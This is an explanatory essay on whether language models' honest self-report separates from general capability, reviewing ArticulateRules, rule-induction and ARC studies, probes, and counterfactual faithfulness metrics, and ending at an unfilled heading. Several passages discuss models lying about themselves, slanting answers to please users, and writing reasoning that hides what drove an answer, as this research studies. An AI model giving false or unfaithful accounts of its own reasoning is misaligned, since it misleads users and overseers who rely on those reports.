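# Whether honest self-report in language models can be separated from general capability

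## What separating honest self-report from capability means

A self-report is anything a language model says about its own beliefs, reasoning, confidence or internal states, such as which rule it applied or how sure it is of an answer. More capable models often give better self-reports, and researchers disagree over whether that shows more honesty or only more skill. The answer matters to people who rely on these reports, such as a doctor who asks a model how confident it is in a diagnosis or a safety team that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. If good self-report comes with capability, the next model will probably be better at it. But if the two can be separated, a very capable model may still give a false account of itself, and no one will be able to tell from its scores on other tests.

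In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to label strings of five words "True" or "False" by a simple rule that it had to work out from examples. One such rule was that the string ends with the word "sharp". The model learned to apply rules of this type almost without error. The researchers then trained it further on sample explanations and asked it to state the rule. It wrote that the input contains the word "sharp" and a noun. This differs from the real rule, because a string with "sharp" in second place and a noun after it fits the stated rule but is False under the real one.

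Some readers will interpret a model's false statement about itself as a lie and others as a lack of skill, but the statement alone supports neither interpretation.

### Honesty, truthfulness and accuracy

The usual definitions come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a paper on the standards that AI speech should meet. In their strongest form they are rules without exceptions:

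- An *honest* system states S only if it believes S.
- A *truthful* system states S only if S is true.
- An *undeluded* system believes S only if S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. A truthful system need not be honest, because it can state truths that it does not believe. A system that believes nothing and never speaks trivially satisfies all three definitions, so a test of honesty has to get the model to commit to an answer and needs a rule for handling refusals.

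Task accuracy is a cruder measure. It is the share of answers that are correct by an outside standard, regardless of what the model believes. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what this leaves out with a hypothetical model whose training text named Abraham Lincoln as the first president of the United States. If that model and one with ordinary training can each either state its belief or depart from it, there are four possible outcomes.

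| | States what it believes | States what it does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it was Washington (true) | "Washington": honest and truthful | "Lincoln": dishonest and untruthful |
| Believes it was Lincoln (false) | "Lincoln": honest but untruthful | "Washington": dishonest but truthful |

An accuracy test marks both "Lincoln" answers wrong and both "Washington" answers right. It therefore fails a model that honestly reports a false belief and passes one that tries to lie but happens to say something true. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) applies the same distinction to wrong answers only, dividing them into capability failures, where the model states a false belief, and dishonesty.

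All of this assumes that a model has beliefs and that someone can find out what they are. *Truthful AI* takes no firm position on how to do this, but suggests ascribing to a system the beliefs that predict its behavior where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behavior. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that departs from the model's belief and is meant to be taken as true. Its more practical stand-in for belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. Other researchers try to infer what a model takes to be true from its internal activity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that honesty has no operational definition where no such method works.

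Because of that difficulty, *Truthful AI* favors standards of truthfulness over standards of honesty. It argues that a developer who wanted a system that could lie with impunity might build one so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. This preference makes sense for a regulator, who wants fewer falsehoods whatever their cause, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what caused them.

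Self-reports are a special case because they are about the model itself. In the "sharp" case, the fact being reported is how the model sorts strings. The researchers could check this from outside by giving the model many strings, including odd ones designed to expose a rule that was close but wrong. They could not directly observe what the model believes about how it sorts. Sherburn and colleagues therefore compare the model's explanation with its behavior, but they still describe their subject as honesty because they want explanations that represent the model's "beliefs". This is reasonable, but a mismatch between explanation and behavior can come from a sincere false belief the model has about itself, which the strict definition does not count as dishonest.

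### Wider uses of the word

Many authors use "honesty" to mean more than agreement between what a model says and what it believes. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) uses it as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness, without attempting a precise taxonomy. (A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.) *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) defines an honest model as one that recognizes what it knows and does not know (self-knowledge) and conveys its knowledge faithfully (self-expression). *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) goes furthest and defines honesty as the capacity to state both what the model believes and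 what is factually accurate.

The definition of honesty affects what a study can show. If factual accuracy is part of honesty, then a model that learns more facts becomes more honest by definition, and no experiment is needed to show that honesty rises with capability. Calibration is a subtler case. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers usually measure it against facts about the world, so a well-calibrated model need not be honest, though they regard expressed uncertainty as a useful sign of honesty. Researchers studying confidence and researchers studying lying can therefore both report results about "honesty" even though they measured entirely different things.

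### Why a self-report can be wrong

The model that wrote "and a noun" may have lacked the information it needed to explain how it sorted the strings. The computation that sorted them may leave nothing behind that the model can use when it writes an explanation, in which case it writes something plausible instead. The model may also have had the information but been unable to put it into words. Or it may have been able to give the right account but given a different one.

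A model's self-report can be wrong because the model lacks the information, lacks the words, or could report correctly and does not. Only the last is dishonesty in the strict sense. The first two are failures of ability, and greater general capability might fix either. Ren and colleagues draw a related distinction between capabilities, which are what a model knows or can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do under given conditions. Dishonesty is a problem of propensity. There is no obvious reason for greater capability to fix it, and a more capable model might give a more convincing false report.

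Li and colleagues' two-part definition fits this scheme only partly. Their self-knowledge corresponds well enough to having the information. But their failures of self-expression include both models that know something and cannot state it accurately, and models that slant an answer to suit the user's views. The second kind looks more like a model that could have said the right thing, so grouping it with the first hides the difference that matters most here.

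The "sharp" model's wrong sentence more likely reflects a lack of ability than dishonesty, because nothing in the set-up rewarded the model for hiding the rule. But that is an inference from the circumstances. The same sentence would deserve more suspicion in a setting where a false account would earn a better grade from a human rater or keep a user happy.

A model can also report the rule correctly without using any information about itself. In this experiment, the prompt that asks for an explanation also contains the labeled examples, so a capable enough model can work out the rule from them. Sherburn and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish introspection from producing the most likely continuation of the text. General capability can therefore improve self-reports by giving the model better information about itself or better words for it, but it can also improve them without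 any self-knowledge.

### What "separable" can mean

In the loosest sense, honesty and accuracy are separable by definition if a model could in principle have one without the other. The four outcomes in the table show that this is possible under the strict use of "honesty". The two could still be correlated in real models, as height and weight are in people.

Honest self-report is statistically separable from general capability if, among existing models of equal general capability, some report on themselves better than others, consistently enough that the difference is not noise. General capability here means what a model's scores on many unrelated tasks have in common, often summarized in one number. Kadavath and colleagues used a similar design. They took two models with the same architecture and roughly the same ability, trained on different data, and taught each to predict whether it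 would answer a trivia question correctly. They then looked only at questions that exactly one model got right. If the predictions depended only on a question's general difficulty, each model should rate the questions it got right no higher than those the other got right.

Honest self-report is causally separable from capability if a developer can change how well a model reports on itself without changing its task performance, or the other way round. Yang and colleagues train models to decline questions they would get wrong, and measure accuracy to check whether the training has damaged the models' existing abilities. Zou and colleagues directly alter a model's internal activity along a direction they associate with honesty. Both kinds of experiment have to measure self-report and task performance, because an intervention that improves self-reports by making the model better at everything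 does not show that the two can be separated.

Either the statistical or the causal claim can be true without the other. Suppose every developer improves self-report and general capability in the same release. The two will then be strongly correlated across released models, even if a developer who tried could change one alone. Conversely, equally capable models may differ in how well they report on themselves because of some accident of their training data that nobody knows how to reproduce. So a strong correlation does not prove that self-report and capability are the same thing, and developers may not know how to change either one even when the correlation is weak.

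### Scale as a confound

Much of the evidence comes from comparing models of different scale, meaning parameter count or training compute. Larger models usually do better at tasks. If they also give better self-reports, task performance and self-report quality will rise together across models of different sizes, whether or not either influences the other. Scale is then a confound, a third factor that affects both and makes their correlation misleading.

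The arithmetic is simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scale correlates with task accuracy at 0.9 and with the quality of self-reports at 0.8. If the relations are linear and scale is the only link, accuracy and self-report will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. That looks like a strong relationship, and it vanishes among models of the same size. The standard correction is the partial correlation, which estimates what remains once scale is held fixed:

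r(A,R | S) = [r(A,R) − r(A,S) · r(R,S)] / √[(1 − r(A,S)²)(1 − r(R,S)²)]

Here A is task accuracy, R is the quality of self-reports, and S is scale. If the observed correlation between A and R is 0.72, their partial correlation after controlling for S is zero. An observed correlation of 0.85 would give a partial correlation of about 0.5, which something other than scale would have to explain.

Ren and colleagues describe how the tests themselves can confuse honesty with capability. Developers often use truthfulness benchmarks to measure honesty, but these mostly measure factual knowledge, so a more capable model looks "more honest" when it has only learned more. The self-report score then includes accuracy, and comparing models of equal size will not remove it.

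Holding scale fixed has other limits. Parameter count is only a rough measure of capability, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in their training. Scale may also improve self-report by improving accuracy, because a model that applies a rule inconsistently has no clear rule to report. In that case, the link between accuracy and self-report is real and will remain among models of equal size. Correcting for general capability itself can remove too much. Knowing what it knows may be part of what makes a model capable, and the correction would then remove some of what is being studied. Scale can also hide a change in self-report, because if larger models were better able to describe themselves but less willing to do so, their scores might hardly change.

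### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

Studies of explanations mostly use the term "faithfulness" rather than "honesty", and they use it for two properties. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it describes the factors that determined the answer. Reasoning has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it, so that different reasoning could have led to a different answer.

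Timing matters for the causal kind, because written reasoning can influence an answer only if it comes before the answer. Researchers call such reasoning a chain of thought. An explanation written after the answer can still be accurate, as the correct rule would have been in the "sharp" case.

A model's written reasoning can be accurate without its answer depending on it, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a model that finds a sum easy may write out the correct steps but would have reached the same total without them. An answer can also depend heavily on written reasoning that leaves out what influenced that reasoning, such as a hint in the prompt about which option the user prefers.

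Both kinds of faithfulness differ from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation sounds to a human reader. A more fluent model can sound more plausible without being more faithful in either sense. An explanation that misses the deciding factors is weak evidence of dishonesty, because the model may have lacked the information or the words to do better, or it may have been able to do better and did not. Low causal faithfulness is even weaker evidence, because a model can write steps that its answer did not need without saying anything false.

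## Asking a model to state a rule it already applies correctly

A model that sorts strings badly has no clear rule to report, so a bad explanation from it reveals very little. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing tasks the model has already mastered and then asking it to explain what it is doing. If two models apply a rule almost perfectly and only one can state it, the difference has to come from articulation, which means putting into words the rule or reason behind one's own behavior.

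Researchers need to know which rule a model is following before they can grade its explanation. This is hard to establish because many rules give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so a high score on those inputs doesn't show which one the model has learned.

### How ArticulateRules works

The "sharp" example comes from ArticulateRules, a set of tests that Sherburn and colleagues published in 2024 after doing most of the work by June 2023. The newest model they tested was the original GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still worth knowing in detail.

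The dataset starts from 29 templates, or "rule functions". The template "starts with the word W" becomes a rule once a program fills in W. Some templates are easy ("contains a digit"), while others combine conditions or depend on order ("words are in reverse alphabetical order"). The program generates strings of five lower-case words or digits and labels each one True or False. The prompt gives the model several dozen labeled strings and one more to label. This is few-shot prompting, where a model learns a task from examples without any change to its weights. The prompt also includes a note that the pattern is very simple and explainable in plain English.

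If every True string contains "dog" in lower case, the rule might concern the word or the exact letters, and only a string with "DOG" can show which. The researchers therefore wrote 15 kinds of adversarial input, which are strings altered to test whether the model has learned a rule that is close but wrong. Some alterations swap a word for a synonym or a translation. Others misspell it, put spaces inside it or move it, and one replaces the string with an instruction to label it True. In the few-shot tests, half the examples in the prompt are altered strings, but never of the kind that the model then has to label. Accuracy is called "in-distribution" on ordinary strings and "out-of-distribution" on altered ones.

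Even this can't prove which rule a model follows. A model that appears to use the rule "contains 'lizard'" might be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that no test string includes. Sherburn and colleagues accept this. They aim for behavior that matches the simple rule at least 90% of the time on kinds of alteration the model has not seen, which is close enough for the simple rule to be a fair description of it.

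The model then has to state the rule. In the multiple-choice version, it sees the labeled strings and two candidate rules, only one of which fits, so guessing scores 50%. In the freeform version, it writes the rule itself, and a person or GPT-4 marks the result. GPT-4 agreed with human marking about 95% of the time. A statement also earns credit if it differs from the intended rule but accurately describes how the model sorts strings. The researchers found no such statement among the 200 they read of the 480 freeform statements from the few-shot tests, or among hundreds more from their training experiments. All the wrong statements contradicted the examples in the prompt.

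### Results from Ada to GPT-4

For each model, the researchers kept the three templates on which that model labeled ordinary strings best. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller versions of GPT-3. Ada has 350 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. GPT-4's size is not public.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels altered strings correctly | Picks the right rule of two | States the rule freely |
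|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 96% | 82% | 51% | 0% |
| Babbage | 92% | 73% | 51% | 0% |
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

Accuracy on ordinary strings hardly varies between the models, while freeform articulation ranges from 0% to 72%. Each model had 96 attempts, 32 problems for each of three templates, so Curie's 1% is one correct statement and GPT-3's 7% is seven. Perhaps more surprisingly, every model except GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice version, even though one of the two options contradicted the examples it had been shown. Unless the format itself confused these models, they had trouble with more than putting the rule into words.

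It seems safe to conclude that a model can apply a rule almost perfectly and still be unable to state it, so articulating a rule is not the same as applying it accurately.

The implications for general capability are much less clear, because two models with equal accuracy on an easy task need not be equally capable. Ada and GPT-4 can both tell whether a string contains a given word, but they differ enormously in almost everything else. Among these five models, freeform articulation rises with scale, as one would expect if it were another product of general capability.

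The models are also not fully matched on accuracy. Their scores on altered strings range from 73% to 93%, and a model that gets a quarter of these strings wrong is not following the intended rule closely enough to be expected to state it. Only GPT-4 scores above 90%, and GPT-3 is just below. These two make the most useful comparison in the table. Their freeform scores differ by 65 points, but their scores on altered strings differ by only about 3 points, which could easily be noise given standard errors of 2.5 and 3.9 points.

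Even these two models differ in how they were trained. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, whereas GPT-3 was a base model that only continued text, and it may have handled requests for an explanation badly for that reason alone. Sherburn and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because GPT-3 still did badly after they trained it further. But that training covered labels and explanations for a small set of rules, which is far narrower than general training in following instructions, so I don't think it rules this explanation out.

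Each model also had its own three templates, so no two rows of the table come from quite the same test. This probably makes the weaker models look better, because their templates used the rules that were easiest for them, so it is unlikely to explain GPT-4's lead.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 may not have been reporting on itself. It could have worked the rule out afresh from the labeled strings in the prompt. The researchers tried this themselves and found that 16 examples were enough to work out every rule. In that case the 72% measures skill at finding patterns, which is part of general capability. Low scores are more informative, because a model that fails could neither report its own process nor work out the rule from the examples. To distinguish self-report from inference, a study has to compare the model with an outside observer who sees the same evidence, as later tests of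 privileged access do.

### Training GPT-3 until it had mastered the rules

Sherburn and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with itself, which removes the differences between models. Before finetuning, it labeled strings well for only a handful of the 29 templates, and better prompts, more examples and written-out reasoning made little difference. Finetuning (further training that changes a model's weights) worked much better. After 300 examples, GPT-3 scored above 90% on ordinary strings for 20 templates. The researchers kept ten templates it had learned and trained it on 500 altered strings. It then scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten.

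The model could not state any of the ten rules, with a freeform score of 0% on each. Training had therefore raised its task accuracy without enabling it to state the rules, while its size stayed the same. This is a causal separation in one direction, since a developer can improve a skill without improving the model's account of it.

The researchers then tried to train this ability directly, using 500 correct explanations covering nine of the ten templates and testing the model on the tenth. They repeated this for each template. Accuracy stayed at 0% on seven templates and reached 5%, 15% and 40% on the other three. Varying the wording of the training explanations and adding worked examples of reasoning brought no clear gain. The model's wrong statements often contained the right word. For the rule that "bat" appears at least three times, it wrote, "Repeats the word 'bat' and contains the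 word 'bat'".

Multiple-choice scores improved more, from an average of 54% to 79% across the ten templates. But before training, the model picked the right option only 8% of the time on "does not start with the word W" and 17% on "does not contain the word W". Guessing would have scored 50%, so something was drawing it toward the wrong option. It may have preferred whichever rule looked most like the example strings, a shortcut that Sherburn and colleagues mention as a weakness of the format. If so, some of the improvement came from reading the options properly rather than from self-knowledge. Which rules were easy also depended on the format, since the template with the best freeform score after training (two words in sorted order) had the worst multiple-choice score.

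The model may also not have fully mastered the rules. The researchers repeated the training with one kind of alteration left out, then tested the model on that kind. Accuracy stayed above 90% on all ten templates for injected instructions, but on only six for inserted spaces and three for Markdown styling such as asterisks around a word. For several templates, what the model learned was partly specific to the alterations it practiced on, so an honest description of its behavior would have been more complicated than the rule.

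Sherburn and colleagues suggest one reason for the zeros, though they did not test it. Training on labels may amount to adding a simple classifier at the end of the network, which converts its final activity into "True" or "False" but gives the model nothing it could use to write an explanation. If they are right, the result depends on how GPT-3 learned the skill, and a model might more easily report rules it learned in other ways. They also say they may not have tried hard enough, and later training experiments on other kinds of self-report have had more success.

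### Checking a stated rule against the model's own labels

No published rerun of ArticulateRules on newer models appears to exist. Current models would probably state far more of the rules than GPT-4 did, but that is a guess. Researchers have since tested similar abilities with different tasks.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reports the closest experiment to this. The researchers gave GPT-4 a task that psychologists had used with people, in which the learner works out what an invented word such as "wudsy" means. The objects vary in size, color and shape, and the word applies to those that fit a hidden rule, such as "blue or small". GPT-4 saw 25 small sets of objects for each rule. For each set, it stated its current rule, labeled the objects, and then received the correct labels. The researchers converted the stated rules into code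 to check whether each rule would have produced the labels GPT-4 gave.

For 34 rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", the rule GPT-4 stated matched its own labels on 96.3% of objects. But by the end GPT-4 had found a rule equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. For example, when the true rule was "circle implies blue", its final rule was "rectangle or triangle". This rule leaves out blue circles but fits 93% of the labels GPT-4 had seen.

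In Loo and colleagues' study, the rule that described a model's labels could differ from the true rule, and GPT-4 did much better at describing its own labels than at finding the true rule. ArticulateRules could hardly have produced this result, because the labels there were nearly perfect, which made the two rules almost the same.

The harder rules, which compare an object with others in its set (such as "same color as another object"), give stronger evidence for this. GPT-4's accuracy on the last quarter of the objects fell to 69%, and its final stated rule was never the true one. Yet in the sample of these rules that was checked, its stated rules still agreed with its labels 95.5% of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer. The stated rules fitted about 77% of the labels already seen. If the errors in the rules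 and the errors in the labels were unrelated, the two would agree on about 60% of objects (0.77 × 0.69 + 0.23 × 0.31), far below the observed 95.5%.

Loo and colleagues conclude that the rule and the labels most likely come from a common representation inside the model. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 followed the rule it had written, since it wrote the rule first in the same response. High agreement would then show that GPT-4 does what it has just said it will do, which is useful but is not a report on a process already under way. Asking for the rule also lowered accuracy on the last quarter by about five points. Without that request, accuracy was 99% for the simpler rules and 74% for the harder ones. ArticulateRules is stricter here because it asks for labels and explanations in separate prompts.

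People also have trouble stating the rules they apply. In the original human study, participants' descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying, but that didn't make the participants dishonest.

### Puzzles that score the rule and the answer separately

The most direct recent evidence comes from puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of abstract reasoning. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most studies grade only the final grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked for the rule and graded it separately.

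The study tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC. Human raters judged whether each stated rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or did not fit them. In one puzzle, the idea was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that encodes each color, and remove the first two. This worked on the examples, although the color numbers were arbitrary.

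When the models received the grids as text and could run Python code, o3 got 76% of the grids right, against 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. (The human figure is less certain, because the raters could not classify about a fifth of the rules that went with people's correct grids.)

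When the models received the grids as images, the pattern reversed, and all three found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The model o3 got 40% of rules and 29% of grids right, Claude 14% and 7%, and Gemini 24% and 6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, for example, which made the answer wrong even when the stated rule was right.

These scores don't measure honesty, because an unintended rule may be an honest account of a shortcut. If Gemini did sort the shapes by color number, its odd explanation was accurate, and a more natural one would have been false. The relevant measure is how often the stated rule matched the grid the model produced, which Beger and colleagues put at over 90% of the cases they examined. They must have allowed for slips in execution or looked at only some of the puzzles, because in the image tests Gemini gave the intended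 rule and a wrong grid on at least 18% of all puzzles. As in the "wudsy" experiment, the model gave its rule and its answer in one response. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran a subset of puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same group every time in only about 55% of cases.

A single correct grid is also weak evidence that a model has mastered a rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested models on them, though they did not score stated rules. The best model got 63% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Any study that counts a task as mastered after one correct answer will include many tasks that the model has not mastered, and some of the model's bad explanations will reflect a poor grasp of the task.

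*MIRAGE* (2024) added examples step by step and recorded when a model first answered a test question correctly and when it first stated the right rule. If a model finds the rule and then applies it, it should be able to state the rule by the time it answers correctly. Models needed fewer examples to answer correctly than to state the rule, so the paper concluded that the answers did not rely on the rule. That may be true, but a model can also get one question right with a partly correct rule or a lucky guess, while the rule it states has to be completely right.

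A model can also be given the correct rule and fail to apply it. In an experiment from *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B received instructions in its prompt for checking whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive: assume they are, read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. The instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

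Stating rules and applying them may still be related. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently. The rank correlation was 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.85 for people. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that, among models that handle both images and text, those that state more correct rules also give more correct answers. But neither correlation controls for general capability, so a more capable model could simply be better at both. The 48 combinations also mix easy and hard games, and an easy game would raise both scores for any model.

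*A2RBench* (2026) instead evaluates the reasoning behind correct answers. It uses a second model to read the solver's chain of thought and judge whether the solver fitted surface details, found an inferior rule or generalized. This distinguishes getting the right answer from finding a good rule, but it assumes that the chain of thought accurately records how the solver reached its answer, which is what a study of honest self-report needs to test.

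### What a probe can read and the model does not state

If a model applies a rule that it cannot state, the rule may still be detectable in its hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Sherburn and colleagues proposed looking there as a next step. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the hidden states. If the probe succeeds and the model's answer is wrong, the hidden states contained the information but the answer did not reflect it.

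Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, found a gap of this kind. They used three yes-or-no questions about what a user's request would require of an AI system: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, as booking a flight would. On Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, probes got all three answers right for 94% of 920 requests. When the researchers asked the model the same questions in words, with four worked examples, it got all three right for 68%. In 30% of cases the probe was right and the model's answer was wrong, while the reverse happened in under 4%. Three other models of similar size showed gaps of 25 to 38 percentage points.

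The comparison favors the probes, which weakens the obvious reading that these models have information they fail to express. Choo and colleagues trained the probes on 1,600 labeled requests, whereas the model was given only written definitions and four examples. Some of the labels also follow conventions that a newcomer could easily get wrong. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as a request that changes nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one. Classifiers trained on the same requests, using only the text and none of the model's internal activity, scored 83% to 86%, at least 15 points above the model's own answers. A large part of the gap may therefore come from training on the labels.

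The hidden states do seem to hold information beyond the wording of a request. On a separate set of requests with misleading wording, the probes got 60% fully right on Llama, while the text-only classifiers got at most 39%. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. Choo and colleagues did not test whether their models, when choosing or using tools, relied on the information the probes found, and they say testing this would require altering the hidden states and watching what changed.

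The questions were also about the user's request, and only marginally about the model. A more direct test of self-report would start with a rule that a model applies reliably but cannot state, use a probe to look for it in the model's hidden states, and then alter those states to see whether the model's labels change. It would also have to train the model to explain the rule as much as it trains the probe to detect it. Otherwise, a difference in their performance could come from the training alone.

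## Faithfulness of self-explanations across model sizes

Researchers can grade a model's stated rule only if they know the correct one, and for most questions no one knows the rule behind the model's answer. For example, nobody can write down how a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. To test explanations of ordinary answers, researchers therefore change the question slightly and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the change influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should reflect it.

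This method is easy to run on dozens of models, which makes it a good way to study the effect of scale. Very small models explain themselves badly, and medium-sized ones do better. Researchers disagree about whether explanations keep improving up to the largest models, and it is unclear how much of the improvement is related to self-knowledge.

### The Counterfactual Test

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether "A man plays a guitar" implies "A man is making music", and the model answers yes. The researcher then changes the first sentence to "A man silently plays a guitar", and the model answers no. Nothing else changed, so the word "silently" must have caused the new answer. If the model's explanation doesn't mention that word, the explanation has left out something that decided the answer.

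Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues turned this idea into a score in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). A program inserts random adjectives and adverbs into a large number of inputs and picks out the cases where the answer changed. The Counterfactual Test (CT) score is the share of those cases in which the explanation mentions the inserted word:

CT = P(explanation mentions the word | the word changed the answer)

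A model can get a perfect CT score even if its explanations carry no information about what influenced its answers. Siegel and colleagues prove this with a hypothetical model that answers at random and gives a copy of the whole input as its explanation. The copy always contains the inserted word, so CT is 1. Real models don't usually do this, but a longer explanation repeats more of the input and so is more likely to include the word.

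The obvious remedy is to also examine the insertions that did not change the answer. The true positive rate, which is the same as CT, is the share of impactful words (those that changed the answer) that the explanation mentions. The false positive rate is the share of all other inserted words that it mentions. The model that copies its input has a rate of 1 on both, and the high false positive rate reveals the copying.

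### Correlating mentions with impact

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by the four researchers behind the 75-model study, proposed a way to combine these. Its Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) measures the correlation between whether the explanation mentions a word and how far the word shifted the model's probabilities for the possible answers. It uses probabilities because a change of answer is a crude measure of a word's effect. The model's choice can change when a word raises an answer's probability only from 49% to 51%, yet may stay the same when a word raises it from 1% to 49%.

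Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues introduced a simpler version, phi-CCT, which only records whether the answer changed. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. If TPR and FPR are the two rates and k is the number of impactful insertions divided by the number of others, then

phi-CCT = √k · (TPR − FPR) / √[(k·TPR + FPR) · (k·(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

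If a model mentions impactful words no more often than other words, the numerator is zero. A model that mentions 70% of all inserted words, whatever their effect, scores 0.7 on CT and 0 on phi-CCT. Across the experimental settings, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT, while CT accounted for less than 10%. The simplification therefore loses little information, and a high CT score alone is very weak evidence about CCT.

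The formula also has an awkward consequence, which appears when a model always mentions 60% of impactful words and 20% of the others, and only the rate at which its answers change varies.

| Impactful words | Mentioned | Other words | Mentioned | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 60 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.27 |

The explanations are equally good in both rows. But in the second row, 200 of the 260 words the model mentions had no effect, so a mention is a much weaker sign that a word mattered. A model whose answers change less often can therefore get a lower phi-CCT with explanations of the same quality. If an added adverb changes larger models' answers less often, which seems likely, phi-CCT will understate how much their explanations have improved.

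### F-AUROC and levels of detail

F-AUROC, the other new metric in the same study, doesn't have this problem. It treats the explanation as a detector of words that mattered, and its length as the detector's sensitivity. The researchers ask for very concise, concise, comprehensive and very comprehensive explanations, and for one with no length specified. Each request produces a true positive rate and a false positive rate, which they plot as a point. The score is the area under the outermost points, joined to the corners of the graph. It is 0.5 if whether the model mentions a word is unrelated to the word's impact, and 1 if the model mentions exactly the words that mattered.

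A model with a single point, at a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.2, has an F-AUROC of 0.70, however often its answers change. If the same model can also reach a true positive rate of 0.9 with a false positive rate of 0.5 when asked for more detail, its F-AUROC rises to 0.76.

F-AUROC partly measures skill at following instructions, which is part of general capability. Siegel and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a model that ignores requests about length to rank below one that can follow them. A model that improved only at following instructions could score higher on F-AUROC without knowing any more about what decided its answers.

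### Results from 75 models

Siegel and colleagues studied 75 models from 13 families: 34 pretrained models, their 34 instruction-tuned versions, and seven proprietary models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Nearly all the models of known size had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. The models answered three kinds of commonsense question: whether one sentence follows from another, which of five answers is right, and which of two sentences makes no sense. For each kind, the researchers tested 20,000 insertions, after using another model to discard all but the most natural-sounding 5% of candidates.

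Within each model family, larger models were more faithful on every metric. Faithfulness also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC had the highest rank correlation with accuracy. This could be because F-AUROC partly measures general capability, or equally because it is the least noisy metric.

In the Qwen 2.5 family (Alibaba's open models, in seven sizes), larger models mentioned more of the words that mattered and fewer of the words that didn't. Verbosity can't explain this trend, because longer explanations would have raised both rates.

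Verbosity does explain much of the difference between pretrained and instruction-tuned models. The pretrained models' prompts contained ten examples with human-written explanations, and the models imitated the length of those explanations, which were short for two of the tasks and long for the third. The models' two rates fell when the explanations were short and rose when they were long. Once the researchers accounted for length, a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version often had about the same trade-off between the two rates.

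This result is useful for separating self-report from other skills because instruction tuning makes a model far better at answering requests, but here it brought no clear gain in faithfulness at a given size. Whatever makes larger models more faithful seems to come mostly from pretraining. Unfortunately, so does most of a model's understanding of the task.

The measurements have weaknesses. The smallest models often failed to answer in the required format, so the results for those sizes are based on fewer observations and include models that could barely do the task. A program checks whether an explanation mentions a word by searching for the word or its stem. It would miss "without a sound" as a reference to "silently", and it would give credit for "the word 'silently' is irrelevant here". Inserting one word at a time also fails to detect redundant reasons. If the input already contains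 a sufficient reason for the answer, adding a second one doesn't change the answer, even if the model relies on both.

### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

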